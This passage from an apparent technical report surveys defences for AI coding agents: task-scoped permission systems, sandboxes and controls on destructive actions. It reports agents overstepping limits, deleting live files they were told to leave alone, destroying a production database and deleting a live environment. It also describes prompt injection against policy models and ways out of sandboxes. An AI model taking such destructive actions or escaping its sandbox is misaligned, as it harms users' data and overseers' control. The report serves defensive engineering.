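The main objection to task-scoped permissions is that whatever decides what a task needs may decide wrongly. *Trust Is Not a Score* cites a study in which leading language models left out permissions a task required and granted others that were sensitive or that the task never used.

A model that omits needed permissions and also grants unneeded ones is harder to correct than one that is generally too strict or too lenient. Suppose a task needs five permissions, and the model grants four of them plus three it doesn't need. A stricter model might drop the three extras but would still leave out the fifth permission, while a more lenient one might add the fifth but keep the extras.

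An attacker may also try to mislead the model that writes the policy. Progent reduces this danger by controlling what the model reads. The model writes the first policy using only the user's request and the list of tools. Before any update, it decides whether one is needed without seeing the result of the latest call, and reads that result only if it decides to update. The three attacks that Shi, He and colleagues tried on this step raised attack success only slightly, even with every expansion accepted.

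Progent's solver compares each new policy with the previous one, so it does not correct a poor first policy. If the first policy allows payments to anyone, later policies can allow the same without approval. A person could review the first policy, but then the protection depends on how carefully they review it.

In PAuth, the model that derives the expected call works from the user's request and never reads the emails or web pages that might contain planted text. Sharma and colleagues accept that it may mistranslate complicated tasks, but they expect such errors to cause unnecessary questions far more often than thefts, because the server refuses any call that does not match its formula. This is plausible, since a theft would require the mistaken formula to match the call the attacker wanted. In their tests on the AgentDojo cases, four models made no errors.

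Causal gating avoids the problem at the moment of decision because it applies the contracts without using a model. The contracts can still be wrong, so Iyer and Suresh Babu recommend giving a tool the higher risk label when in doubt. When they let planted text record that the user had approved a recipient, the attack success rate rose back to 25%. Only trusted steps, such as a confirmation by the user, should be able to record an approval.

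Aletheia depends on a model to translate the repository's instructions. If the model misses an upload, Aletheia will not test whether the upload was necessary, so it checks the translation for omissions before running anything. Elastic least privilege enforces its ceiling whatever the agent or any advising model does, but someone has to label the tools. If a tool that can send data outside isn't labeled as such, the ceiling will permit the combination it should forbid.

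A fixed outer limit reduces the harm from all of these errors. Progent lets an organisation write general rules that no task's policy can override, and the credential limits described in the previous section have the same effect.

### Measuring more than blocked attacks

A system that refuses every call will stop every attack but complete no work. Causal gating had a milder form of this problem at λ = 0.5. It let no attack succeed, the same as at λ = 2, but it failed half of the tasks that needed an authorised risky action, because it kept selecting dangerous shortcuts and then withholding the tools they required. Measured only by attack success, the two settings would look equally good.

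A false denial is a refusal of something the task legitimately requires, and the false-denial rate is the share of legitimate requests that are refused. Even a low rate can disrupt a long task. If a system wrongly refuses 2% of legitimate calls, independently of one another, an agent that makes 40 legitimate calls has about a 55% chance (1 − 0.98⁴⁰) of at least one false denial. The agent may find another way to do the work, so studies should also report how many tasks it completes when nobody is attacking it.

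The four systems with published tests report different things:

| System | Attacks | Legitimate work | Reported burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, on AgentDojo | Success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | Task completion about the same | 6% of policy updates were expansions |
| PAuth | Blocked 634 of 634 calls | Authorised 100 of 100 tasks | No extra questions on the 100 tasks |
| Causal gating, λ = 2 | Success fell from 25% to 0 against a simpler filter | Completed every task | About 17% more tokens |
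| Aletheia | Flagged 314 of 314 files | Flagged 3 of 85 harmless files | 44 seconds and $0.22 per harmless file |

These figures cannot be used to rank the systems, because the tests differ and Aletheia examines files rather than an agent's calls. Three of the four teams also wrote at least some of their own test tasks. Delay is harder to judge than attack success. Progent calls a language model to write the first policy and may call it again after each step, but its main results do not show the added time.

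It would also help to measure how much unneeded access remains, because two systems may block the same attacks in a test while one lets the agent read far more. Parkinson and colleagues suggest multiplying the amount of extra authority an agent holds by the time it holds it. In their repair example, reading has a weight of 1 and writing a weight of 3. The agent had permission to read for 12 minutes and to write for 6, for a total of 12 × 1 + 6 × 3 = 30 weighted minutes. Holding both permissions for 20 minutes would have totaled 80. This measure can show an improvement even when no attack takes place, though the result depends on the chosen weights.

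Finally, these tests focus on attackers, but no attacker was involved in the deletions at Replit and PocketOS. An agent may have a tool that its task requires and mistakenly use it on the wrong database. PAuth's altered calls come closest to testing this, since a wrong recipient is just as wrong whether an attacker or a confused agent chose it. For the other systems, researchers could add tasks in which a test copy and a live system have similar names, and count how often the permissions stop the agent from changing the wrong one.

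## Sandboxes: limiting files, processes and network access

Progent and similar systems decide whether a tool call may run. But a call such as "run the tests" may start dozens of other programs, and the permission system checks none of them. A sandbox limits the files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. The operating system or a virtual machine enforces these limits on the command and every program it starts.

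Suppose a developer lets an agent run "npm test", and a faulty test tries to empty the developer's documents folder. The command matches the permission rule, so the harness runs it. If a sandbox permits writing only to the project's folder, the operating system blocks the deletion. The sandbox needs no rule about tests or deletions because it limits file access regardless of the command's text.

A permission prompt is not such a boundary, though it can look like one. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before its file tools read or write outside the folder where it started, but Anthropic points out that a command the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can.

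### File isolation

On Linux, several harnesses use bubblewrap, a program that gives a command its own restricted view of the computer. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex uses it to make the whole file system read-only to the command, except for chosen folders. Codex also gives the command a separate list of processes, so the command cannot interfere with the developer's other programs. On macOS, Codex uses Seatbelt, a built-in feature that applies a profile of allowed and denied operations. On Windows, it runs commands under a version of the user's login with fewer rights.

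Claude Code also uses bubblewrap and Seatbelt. By default, a sandboxed command can write to the folder where the session started, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. It can read almost the whole computer, and Anthropic warns that this includes credential files. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block, so users have to name the ones they want to protect. They can also block the entire home folder and then allow the current project.

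These defaults would not have hidden the token that PocketOS's agent found in an unrelated file, because they restrict where a command can write much more tightly than what it can read.

Some files inside a writable folder also need protection, because other programs will later load or run them. Git, the usual program for tracking versions of code, runs scripts called hooks at moments such as when a developer saves a set of changes. If a sandboxed command could write a hook, the hook might later run outside the sandbox with the developer's full access. Claude Code therefore blocks sandboxed commands from changing Git's hooks or Claude Code's own settings. Codex makes the project's whole ".git" folder read-only.

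Joshi adds that a sandbox must also block renaming a protected file or any folder above it. Otherwise a command could move the file aside and put another in its place.

### Network isolation

A harness can isolate a command from the network with an outbound proxy, a program that forwards requests to permitted addresses. In Claude Code this works as follows:

1. The command starts without a direct route to the network. On Linux it runs in a separate network space with no outside connection. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks connections other than the one to the proxy.
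2. The proxy runs on the same computer but outside the sandbox. Claude Code sets variables that direct common programs, such as npm, to send their requests through it.
3. The proxy compares the name of the requested site with a list of permitted domains and a list of forbidden ones.
4. It forwards requests to permitted domains and refuses requests to forbidden ones. For any other domain, the command waits for a decision, which usually comes from the user or a classifier. A stricter setting refuses all such requests.

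The list of permitted domains starts empty. A program that does not use the proxy variables cannot connect, even to a permitted domain. This applies to most database drivers and to plain SSH, a common way of logging in to another computer.

"Ping" cannot leave the sandbox either. A working network sandbox would probably have stopped the attack described earlier that used "ping" to leak keys through an address lookup, because ordinary lookups do not go through the proxy.

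The proxy also blocks connections to a permitted name if it leads only to a local address. This matters on cloud servers, where programs can often obtain credentials from a special local address. By default, the proxy does not decrypt traffic, so it can identify the site a command contacts but not what the command sends there.

### Why each is weak without the other

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox needs both file and network isolation. Without network isolation, a hijacked agent could read a developer's SSH keys and send them to an attacker. Without file isolation, the agent could escape the sandbox and reach the network.

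A command could escape the sandbox by changing a file that runs automatically. For example, it could add instructions to the startup file for the developer's terminal, and the next terminal opened would run them outside the sandbox. Anthropic gives this as a reason to turn off file isolation only for work the user trusts not to widen its own access.

Protecting against accidents also requires both kinds of isolation, because each prevents damage that the other does not. File isolation stops a faulty script from emptying the documents folder, and network isolation can block a mistaken deletion request to a cloud service.

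### Tools that run outside the boundary

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. It does not cover Claude Code's own file tools, MCP servers or hooks (commands that run at set points in a session). If a user blocks a folder only in the sandbox's list of unreadable files, Claude Code's reading tool can still open it. The sandbox's list of permitted domains does not limit the tool that fetches web pages. The file and web tools follow permission rules instead, while a local MCP server runs with the user's full access.

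Bolin explained that Codex's sandbox has the same gap for MCP servers. One of Joshi's requirements is that a harness hide stored logins from every tool. Crewroom did not meet this requirement when Joshi assessed it.

An operator can close the gap by running the whole harness inside a sandbox. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a separate program, does this by applying bubblewrap or Seatbelt to Claude Code itself, which also restricts its file tools and MCP servers. Running the harness in a container or virtual machine has the same effect and provides stronger isolation.

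### Operating-system sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

These boundaries differ mainly in how much the agent shares with the host, the computer it runs on. A container is a package of files and programs that runs in its own environment but normally uses the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls files, memory and devices. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system.

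| Boundary | Shared with the host | Separate from the host | Effort to set up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Kernel, installed programs and the real file system, subject to limits | Route to the network | Low |
| Container | Kernel, and any folder the operator connects | Installed programs, most files and network settings | Medium or higher |
| Virtual machine | Physical hardware, and any folder the operator connects | Kernel and the whole operating system | High |

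The effort ratings come from Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, which recommends a virtual machine when an organisation requires kernel-level separation. A flaw in the host's kernel could let a program escape from an operating-system sandbox or a container. A program in a virtual machine would also have to get past the software that simulates the computer.

This difference matters most against a skilled attacker. An agent is unlikely to exploit a kernel flaw by mistake, so for preventing accidents, it probably matters more which folders the operator connects to the container. A container starts without the host's files, and the operator usually gives the agent the project by connecting the real folder. If that folder is writable, the agent can delete its contents just as it could without a container.

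According to Barbaste and colleagues, Hermes, an open-source harness from Nous Research, skips its check for dangerous commands when they run in a container, unless the user has connected a folder from the host.

Anthropic also advises users to run Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime whenever they switch off approval prompts. The built-in sandbox is not enough, because an unattended agent could still cause harm through tools that run outside it.

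### What eleven harnesses provide

Barbaste and colleagues compared eleven harnesses by reading their source code. Most of the versions date from July 2026, but for Claude Code they used a copy of the source that had been circulating since March.

| Isolation | Harnesses |
|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox for Linux, macOS and Windows | Codex, Gemini CLI |
| Operating-system sandbox that the user has to turn on | Claude Code |
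| Containers or other separate environments that the operator selects | OpenHands, Mini-SWE-Agent, Hermes |
| None built in | Mistral Vibe, Pi, OpenCode, Aider, OpenClaw |

Almost half of the harnesses therefore rely on permission rules, the user's attention or protection the user adds. OpenCode, a popular open-source harness, allows most actions inside the project by default, but asks before accessing folders elsewhere or reading ".env" files, which often contain passwords. Barbaste and colleagues describe this as the inverse of Codex's approach. Hermes also provides no isolation when it runs commands directly on the user's computer.

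A feature called a "sandbox" in a harness's code does not always restrict what an agent can access. In OpenCode, the word refers to worktrees, which are separate working copies of a repository. A worktree keeps an agent's edits apart from the developer's, but a command running there can still write elsewhere on the computer.

Pi's developers deliberately left out a sandbox, arguing in the documentation that a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Claude Code's built-in sandbox has gaps, so this worry is reasonable. But Pi's tools run with all of the user's permissions unless the user installs an extension to confine them, and even a partial sandbox would limit the damage from many faulty scripts.

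Building a sandbox takes thousands of lines of code, but the size of a harness does not predict whether it has one. Hermes has about 642,000 lines but no operating-system isolation of its own. Its developers focused instead on detecting hostile text and dangerous commands.

The comparison is good evidence of what these programs contain, but it does not measure how many people turn the sandboxes on or how well they enforce their limits. Anthropic's current documentation still describes Claude Code's sandbox as off until the user enables it, as it was in March. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside WSL2, a Linux environment within Windows.

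### Fewer approval prompts

A sandbox can replace some approval prompts, because a command that cannot reach anything valuable needs less checking. Claude Code has two sandbox modes with the same limits on files and network access. In "auto-allow" mode, most sandboxed commands run without a prompt. In "regular permissions" mode, they go through the usual permission checks.

Even in auto-allow mode, Claude Code can prompt the user for approval before it deletes a critical folder, runs a command that matches a specific ask rule, or contacts a new domain.

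Codex combines its sandbox with rules that allow particular commands, forbid them or require the user's approval. When a command needs approval, a separate model session can review it first. If the reviewer gives no valid answer in time, Codex treats that as a refusal.

*Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. Anthropic did not publish the number of users or sessions, the period, or how it made the comparison. Its staff may also have been better than most users at setting up the sandbox.

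The figure also dates from October 2025, when Claude Code required user approval for most commands by default. In recent versions, a classifier makes many of those decisions, so turning on the sandbox today would probably make less difference.

A count of prompts does not measure safety, although Anthropic described the reduction in prompts as safe. Auto-allow mode lets commands change project files without a prompt, even in Manual mode, where the file-editing tools would require one. A developer who turns on auto-allow protects the rest of the computer but may lose a chance to stop a bad command inside the project.

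### The deletion of 48,000 files

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer had asked it to repair software that analyses historical stock-options data. The developer told it to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone.

Ten of the eleven repair jobs went smoothly. In the last one, the agent had to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the files for testing. The old mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to another location, in this case the developer's live files. When the agent cleared out the mirror, the deletion went through the junctions and removed about 55,550 files, of which only about 7,300 should have been deleted.

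The deletion took 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. It also destroyed the contents and history that Git had stored. Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore the files.

A limit on where commands could write would have contained this if it had excluded the live files. In Claude Code, the developer would have needed to turn on the sandbox and either start the session in a folder without the live files or add them to the "denyWrite" list. The agent could then have read the live files for its tests, but the operating system would have blocked it from deleting them.

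Turning on the sandbox might not have been enough. If the agent started in a folder that held both the mirror and the live files, the default settings would have let it write to both. If the developer was running Claude Code directly on Windows, the built-in sandbox was not available. In that case, a container or virtual machine with the live files mounted read-only would have been the better choice.

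The two harnesses would also have treated the Git history differently. Claude Code protects only certain files inside ".git", so that ordinary commands such as "git commit" can write to the rest. Codex's read-only rule would probably have saved the history if the repository was in the agent's working folder, but not the live files beside it. The rule also means that "git commit" has to run outside the sandbox.

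The account rests on one Reddit post, which has since disappeared, and TechRadar's second article calls the deletion alleged. Most Reddit commenters blamed the developer for not keeping a copy of the repository on another computer. A copy would have made recovery much easier but would not have stopped the deletion. The developer had told the agent to leave the originals alone, and it deleted them anyway while clearing a folder it was allowed to clear.

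### What a sandbox does not limit

A sandbox cannot make a powerful credential harmless. Suppose a company runs an agent in a virtual machine, behind a proxy that permits connections to the company's cloud provider because the agent has to check on test servers there. If the machine also contains a production token, the agent can send the provider a request to delete the production database. Neither the virtual machine nor the proxy stops the request, because it goes to a permitted address, and the provider accepts it because the token is valid.

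In the PocketOS case, a sandbox's protection could have depended on its list of permitted domains. Claude Code's default sandbox would have let the agent read the token, but the agent's request to Railway would have needed approval unless someone had already permitted Railway's domain. A team that hosts its application with Railway might well have done that long before.

Data can also leave through permitted services. Allowing GitHub so that the agent can download code also opens a route for uploading code. Anthropic warns that any sandbox with network access can leak whatever the agent can read. It adds that the files Claude reads go to the model's provider with or without a sandbox.

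Operators can reduce the danger by keeping credentials away from sandboxed commands. Before each command, Gemini CLI removes environment variables whose names or values look like credentials, such as names containing "TOKEN" or "SECRET". Claude Code can remove the variables a user lists. It can also give a command a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real credential in requests to approved sites. The command can still use the credential for anything those sites accept.

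Anthropic's cloud sessions go further by using a credential broker for the user's GitHub token. According to Anthropic, the broker checks what the agent is trying to send, for example to make sure that code goes only to the configured branch of the repository. A list of permitted domains cannot limit the operation itself in this way.

### Checking the boundary

In 2026, agents in misconfigured test environments reached real outside systems, so operators have to check that isolation works. Anthropic has changed its designs after failures at sandbox boundaries and along permitted network routes, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026).

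Users can test a sandbox by having the agent try something that the sandbox should block. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to run a few test commands, one of which tries to create a file in the user's home folder. Claude has to run the commands, because those that users type themselves at Claude Code's shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox.

It is especially important to check that the sandbox has started, because Claude Code by default runs commands without it if a required program is missing. This is the opposite of the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. An organisation can change the "failIfUnavailable" setting so that Claude Code does not start in this case.

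Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime has a safer default. If its settings file is missing, it blocks network access and nearly all file writes. If the file exists but is invalid, the runtime does not start.

On Linux, the runtime builds its list of protected files once, at launch, so it may miss sensitive files that the agent creates later, for example by downloading another repository. Anthropic advises users to review the writable folders after an unattended run, along with anything the session created.

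### Broken builds and the temptation to switch it off

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because somebody has to configure each new capability. A build may fail because it downloads a library from a domain that is not on the allowed list, or because a tool saves temporary files outside the project. Tests that need a database may fail because the database driver ignores the proxy. A build in a container may also need programs that are installed on the developer's computer but not in the container.

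The sandbox can also be hard to set up. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox needs bubblewrap and a second program, socat, which carries network traffic to the proxy. Recent versions of Ubuntu, a common form of Linux, block bubblewrap until an administrator adds an exception.

When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may try to run it again outside. In Manual mode the user has to approve the second attempt, and in auto mode a classifier reviews it. If the user has switched off permission prompts, the command runs without approval. An allow rule can also approve it, so a rule written to avoid a prompt may let the command run outside the sandbox. Claude Code has a strict mode that prevents these second attempts.

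Users can also exclude a command from the sandbox permanently. Anthropic gives the example of "docker compose", which starts containers according to a file in the project. If a user excludes it, the agent can edit that file inside the sandbox and then run "docker compose" outside it with the user's full access.

When a sandbox blocks a build, permitting the one folder or domain the build needs is safer than excluding the command from the sandbox or turning the sandbox off. It also takes longer, because the developer has to find out what the build was trying to reach. A developer with a deadline may prefer one of the other two options, but both also remove the protection from later work unless somebody reverses the change.

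## Limiting what an agent can change or delete

An agent that needs write access to a live system can damage it even from inside a well-built sandbox. The operator can still have someone check each change before it takes effect, and can make sure the team is able to recover from a mistaken deletion.

### Four properties of an action

People call an action "destructive" when they mean any of four things:

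- it writes, meaning it changes something outside the agent
- it destroys, meaning it removes or overwrites something that already existed
- nobody can undo it
- it affects many systems.

These properties often occur separately, as the following examples show.

| Action | Writes | Destroys | Can someone undo it? | Systems or people affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a file from storage that keeps old versions | Yes | Yes | Yes, by restoring the old version | One file |
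| Email a customer's home address to a stranger | Yes | No | No | One customer |
| Add a firewall rule that blocks all traffic | Yes | No | Yes, by removing the rule | Every service behind the firewall |
| Run a very slow report on a live database | No | No | Yes, by stopping the report | Everyone using the database |

A harness that only separates reading from writing would treat the first three actions alike, although only the email has a permanent effect. It would also let the slow report run without anyone's approval.

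An error can be serious because of how much it affects, even if it destroys no data. Fortune (2017) quotes Amazon's account of an outage at its storage service, S3. An employee following an established procedure mistyped one input in a command meant to remove a few servers used for billing. The command removed a larger set of servers, which supported two other parts of S3. No AI agent was involved.

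MCP servers can describe some of these properties to a harness. A post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog explains four yes-or-no hints that a server can attach to a tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with outside systems. If a tool has no hints, the harness should assume that it makes destructive changes, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with outside systems, which is a sensible default. The hints come from the server, so a harness should rely on them only if it trusts that server.

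*Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that the hints do not directly specify which action would reverse a call, who has the authority to restore what was lost, what recovery would cost, or how long it would remain possible.

### What it takes to undo an action

*Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action a reversible if there is a second action a⁻¹ such that

exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) ≡ id

An action is reversible if running it and then its inverse leaves everything as it was. Few actions on live systems meet this standard exactly. Restoring a deleted database brings back the records, but customers will have gone without the service in the meantime.

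*Task-State Governance* (2026) therefore adds a middle category, compensatable actions, whose effects a later action can offset. If an agent sends a customer the wrong notice, it can send a cancellation, but the customer has still read the first message and may have acted on it.

*POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that prepare in advance to undo their changes. SagaLLM writes a compensating action for each step when it plans the work, and runs these actions in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS, which repairs faults, groups its changes into transactions. A separate "undo agent" keeps a list of executed actions and can reverse a transaction.

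Returning an agent to an earlier point in its conversation does not reverse what it did outside the conversation. *Revisable by Design* separates the agent's information from its changes to the world for this reason. If an agent pays an invoice and the operator then restores the agent to a point before the payment, the agent has no memory of paying and may pay again. *Can You Undo It?* mentions ACRFence, a system that records irreversible effects to limit such repeats.

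POLAR searches for a sequence of tools that would reverse a proposed call, and rejects the call if its reversibility score is too low. In tests, POLAR checked that sequence against the available information about the current state but did not simulate the complete result. It could therefore accept a deletion because a restore tool exists, even if the backup is unusable.

### Proposing a change instead of making it

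An operator can give an agent a read-only credential by default and provide a separate route for changes. The agent prepares a proposal, and a person or a release system with write access applies it. With code, this usually takes four steps:

1. The agent edits the code on a branch, a separate line of work that does not affect the released version.
2. It opens a pull request.
3. Automated tests run, and a person reviews the changes.
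4. Someone merges the changes into the main branch, from which the team makes releases.

A protected branch makes the review compulsory. GitHub rejects changes pushed directly to such a branch and can require another user's approval before a merge. The protection fails if the agent holds an administrator's token that can switch it off. Many teams also release software automatically after each merge, so approving a merge to their branch means approving a change to production.

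Infrastructure changes need a similar process. Terraform works from a written description of the infrastructure and keeps a "state file" that records which real resources it manages. The command "terraform plan" compares the description, the state file and the live resources, and lists what Terraform would create, change or destroy. Running "terraform apply" makes those changes, and running "terraform destroy" deletes every resource recorded in the state file.

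The agent can save a Terraform plan to a file for a person to read and apply. Terraform then makes only the changes in that file, and won't apply them if the Terraform state has changed since the agent created the plan. This prevents a reviewer from approving one set of changes and unknowingly applying another.

The agent's credential should be unable to apply the plan. Otherwise the review is only an instruction, and the agent could skip it.

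### Deletion protection and delayed deletion

Deletion protection is a setting that makes a service refuse to delete a resource until someone turns the setting off. It guards against mistaken delete commands no matter who sends them, but an agent that can turn it off can still delete the resource in two steps. On AWS, the operation that resizes a database can also turn off its deletion protection, so an agent with permission to resize a database may also be able to remove the protection.

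The setting also protects only the database as a whole, not the records inside it. It would not have stopped the Prisma accident described earlier, because the tool emptied the tables but left the database in place.

With delayed deletion, the service hides a resource at once but erases it later. Railway now keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours. Storage that keeps old versions of each file works similarly. The delay has to be long enough for someone to notice the deletion. If an agent deletes a rarely used database at 6 p.m. on a Friday and the team returns at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours have passed, so a 48-hour delay is too short. The agent should also not be allowed to erase the hidden copy early.

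### Backups under a different credential

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent cannot delete it. At PocketOS, a single request deleted both the live data and the backups stored in the same volume. A safer design keeps backups in a separate account, where a scheduled program can add new ones but no credential on a developer's machine can delete them.

Someone also has to test the backups by restoring them, because an untested backup may be incomplete. Even a nightly backup that restores correctly may lack most of a day's changes.

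### A second person's approval

One way to apply Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege is to require two people for a change to production. The release system holds the production credential and uses it only after someone other than the requester has approved the change.

The developer who started the agent should not count as the second person. If the agent works under that developer's account, it may be able to approve its own request in the developer's name. Even if it cannot, the developer has often followed the agent's reasoning and is likely to share its mistaken assumptions.

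### DataTalks.Club: the wrong state file

DataTalks.Club runs free courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, lost and then recovered the database of its course platform in February 2026. An earlier section mentioned this case as an example of two sites sharing infrastructure. He describes what happened in detail in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* and in a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

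1. Grigorev added a new website to the Terraform project that already ran the course platform. This saved him perhaps $5–10 a month.
2. At about 10 p.m. on 26 February, he had Claude Code run Terraform on his new laptop. The state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to create all of it again. He expected five or six new resources and saw about a hundred. The agent was running without permission prompts, so by the time he stopped it, Terraform had already created some of them.
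3. He asked the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those, using AWS's command-line program. He says he told it to leave production alone and show him the list first.
4. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from the old computer and told the agent about the archive, so that it could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder. This replaced the new state file, which listed the duplicates, with the old one, which listed production. Grigorev did not notice.
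5. The agent could not delete some resources individually and proposed "terraform destroy" as a simpler method. Grigorev thought this would remove only the duplicates and let it run. At about 11 p.m. Terraform destroyed the platform's database, servers, load balancers and private network.

Production became vulnerable when the agent restored the old state file, because Terraform destroys only what its state file lists. Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a small set-up mistake on the new laptop. The missing state file explains the duplicates, but if it had stayed missing, the last command would not have destroyed production.

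Grigorev was calm at first because AWS took a snapshot of the database every night at 2 a.m., but the snapshots were gone too. AWS support later told him that the deletion request had covered them. He upgraded his support contract, which added about 10% to his AWS bill, and learned about 40 minutes later that Amazon still held a snapshot he could not see. Amazon restored the database from it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows, and Grigorev reports that all the homework was there.

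Only AWS could therefore reverse the deletion, and Grigorev did not know that the hidden copy existed. While he waited, he was working out how to rebuild the current course's records. He expected to lose those of older courses for good.

Each control would have acted at a different moment, and some would have helped much more than others.

| Control | When it would have acted | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
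| Read-only access for the agent | When the agent first applied changes | No duplicates, and so nothing to clean up |
| A saved plan that a person applies | At the first "apply", and again before "destroy" | A list with the production database on it |
| Protected branch | Not at all | The agent ran Terraform from the laptop and did not need to change the main branch |
| Deletion protection in AWS | When Terraform tried to delete the database | Database kept, but servers still lost |
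| Delayed deletion that the customer can reverse | After the deletion | Recovery the same night, without AWS support |
| Backups under another credential | After the deletion | Recovery the same night, perhaps without the latest day's work |
| A second person's approval | Before "destroy" | A fresh look at the list, but Grigorev worked alone |

### What Grigorev changed

Grigorev moved the state file to shared storage so that he can't lose it by changing laptops. He also turned on deletion protection in both AWS and Terraform. With its setting on, Terraform rejects any plan that would destroy the protected resource, so "terraform destroy" would stop before deleting anything. The Terraform setting works only while the resource is still in the configuration.

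He now keeps extra backups that Terraform does not manage, in storage that retains old versions. Every night, after AWS makes its regular backup, a program builds a new database from it and runs a simple query to check that the data is readable. The program then stops the new database and deletes the previous night's copy. This leaves him with a recent replacement that he can start if production fails.

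Agents no longer run Terraform commands for him. He has a plan generated, reads it and runs the commands himself.

These changes make the same accident much less likely, and they suit a small project. They leave one weakness, which he partly acknowledges. He kept everything in one AWS account and notes that someone can still remove the deletion protections from the command line. If his own AWS login remains on the laptop, the ban on running commands relies on the harness to enforce it. A program that got around the harness could turn off the protections and might also be able to delete the backups.

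Grigorev told Rootly that a team should use separate accounts for development and production, so that an agent working in development cannot reach live data. He judged this too much work for a single person. He also rejected Atlantis, a system that applies Terraform changes only through a shared release process, because he would be approving his own requests.

### The Kiro interruption at AWS

A larger company can supply the second person that Grigorev lacked, but it has to require that person's approval. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* describes a February 2026 Financial Times report on an AWS outage. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that a system used by customers was down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. Engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate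 the environment". The agent had the same permissions as its operator, and the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had inquired about it. According to The Decoder, Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

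TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted an environment. The 13-hour figure and the account of the agent's decision therefore rest on unnamed sources. Both sides agree that one service failed in December and that somebody had too much access, but they disagree about a second outage. Amazon called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the outage happened elsewhere in Amazon.

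Amazon's reply mostly concerns who was to blame. If the press account is right, the interruption required both the agent's decision and a role that allowed it. The argument for least privilege holds whichever was the greater fault, because a narrower role would have prevented the damage. Amazon's explanation supports that argument, as does its response, which included mandatory peer review for production access. In its guidance to customers, AWS rates the risk of not limiting agents' privileges as "High".

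Amazon says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, which suggests that agents need no special limits. It told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes are more frequent with AI tools, but its public statement includes no figures. A company might reasonably give broad permissions to an experienced engineer who would hesitate before deleting a live environment, but refuse them to an agent that treats deletion as an ordinary repair. One disputed incident cannot show whether agents make such mistakes more often.

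Restricting the agent's access more tightly would not have prevented another Amazon outage, on its shopping website in March 2026, because a person made the change. Amazon says an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and that its systems let the error have a broader impact than it should have. A staged release, in which the team applies a change to a few servers first and continues only if they keep working, might have helped.

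*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites internal documents in which an executive promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. Amazon denies adding approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. Both accounts could be true if the extra checks apply to every change, whatever tool the engineer used.

### Reviewers may pass a harmful plan

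Reviewing an agent's proposed changes protects production only if the reviewer notices what is wrong with them. TechTarget cites a SonarSource survey of 1,100 developers in which 96% of respondents did not trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, yet only 48% always checked it before committing. SonarSource sells a code-checking tool, so it benefits from this finding, and the survey covers code rather than infrastructure plans, but the gap is large. A later section covers how carefully people review an agent's actions.

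Grigorev noticed the hundred new resources immediately because he knew roughly how many to expect. An hour later he saw "terraform destroy" and let it run. That command looks the same whichever resources it will delete, so reading it carefully would not have revealed the problem. A list of the affected resources, with the production database at the top, probably would have revealed it.

A tired reader can miss a dangerous change even in a complete list. Terraform can change some settings only by deleting a resource and creating a new one. A plan may contain 40 harmless edits and one "replacement" that would erase a database and leave an empty one in its place. A program can search each plan for deletions and replacements of anything that stores data, and block the plan until a second person has approved those lines separately.

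The stronger answer to the objection is to add safeguards that don't depend on how closely anyone reads the plan. If a reviewer approves the replacement by mistake, deletion protection can still block it, and an isolated backup can restore any lost data.

### Undoing does not recall disclosed data

Deletion protection, delays and backups can preserve data, but they cannot undo a leak. In the attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated, the agent published its user's salary in a public pull request. The user could delete the pull request, but anyone who had copied the text would still have it.

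A classification based only on changes to the outside world can miss disclosure. *Revisable by Design* holds that an action which changes nothing outside the agent never needs a rollback. That is true of the systems the agent reads from, but the agent can still disclose what it has read, as in the earlier example of private code. *Can You Undo It?* explicitly addresses disclosure for tools that return or send information.

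Some disclosures have a partial remedy. If an agent leaks a password, the owner can replace it so that the leaked copy stops working, but there is no equivalent remedy for a leaked salary or medical record.

An undo button may do harm if people trust it too much. *Task-State Governance* warns of a "dangerous illusion of complete reversibility". Its system shows users which steps a rollback would restore, marks the effects it cannot compensate for automatically, and locks the irreversible ones.

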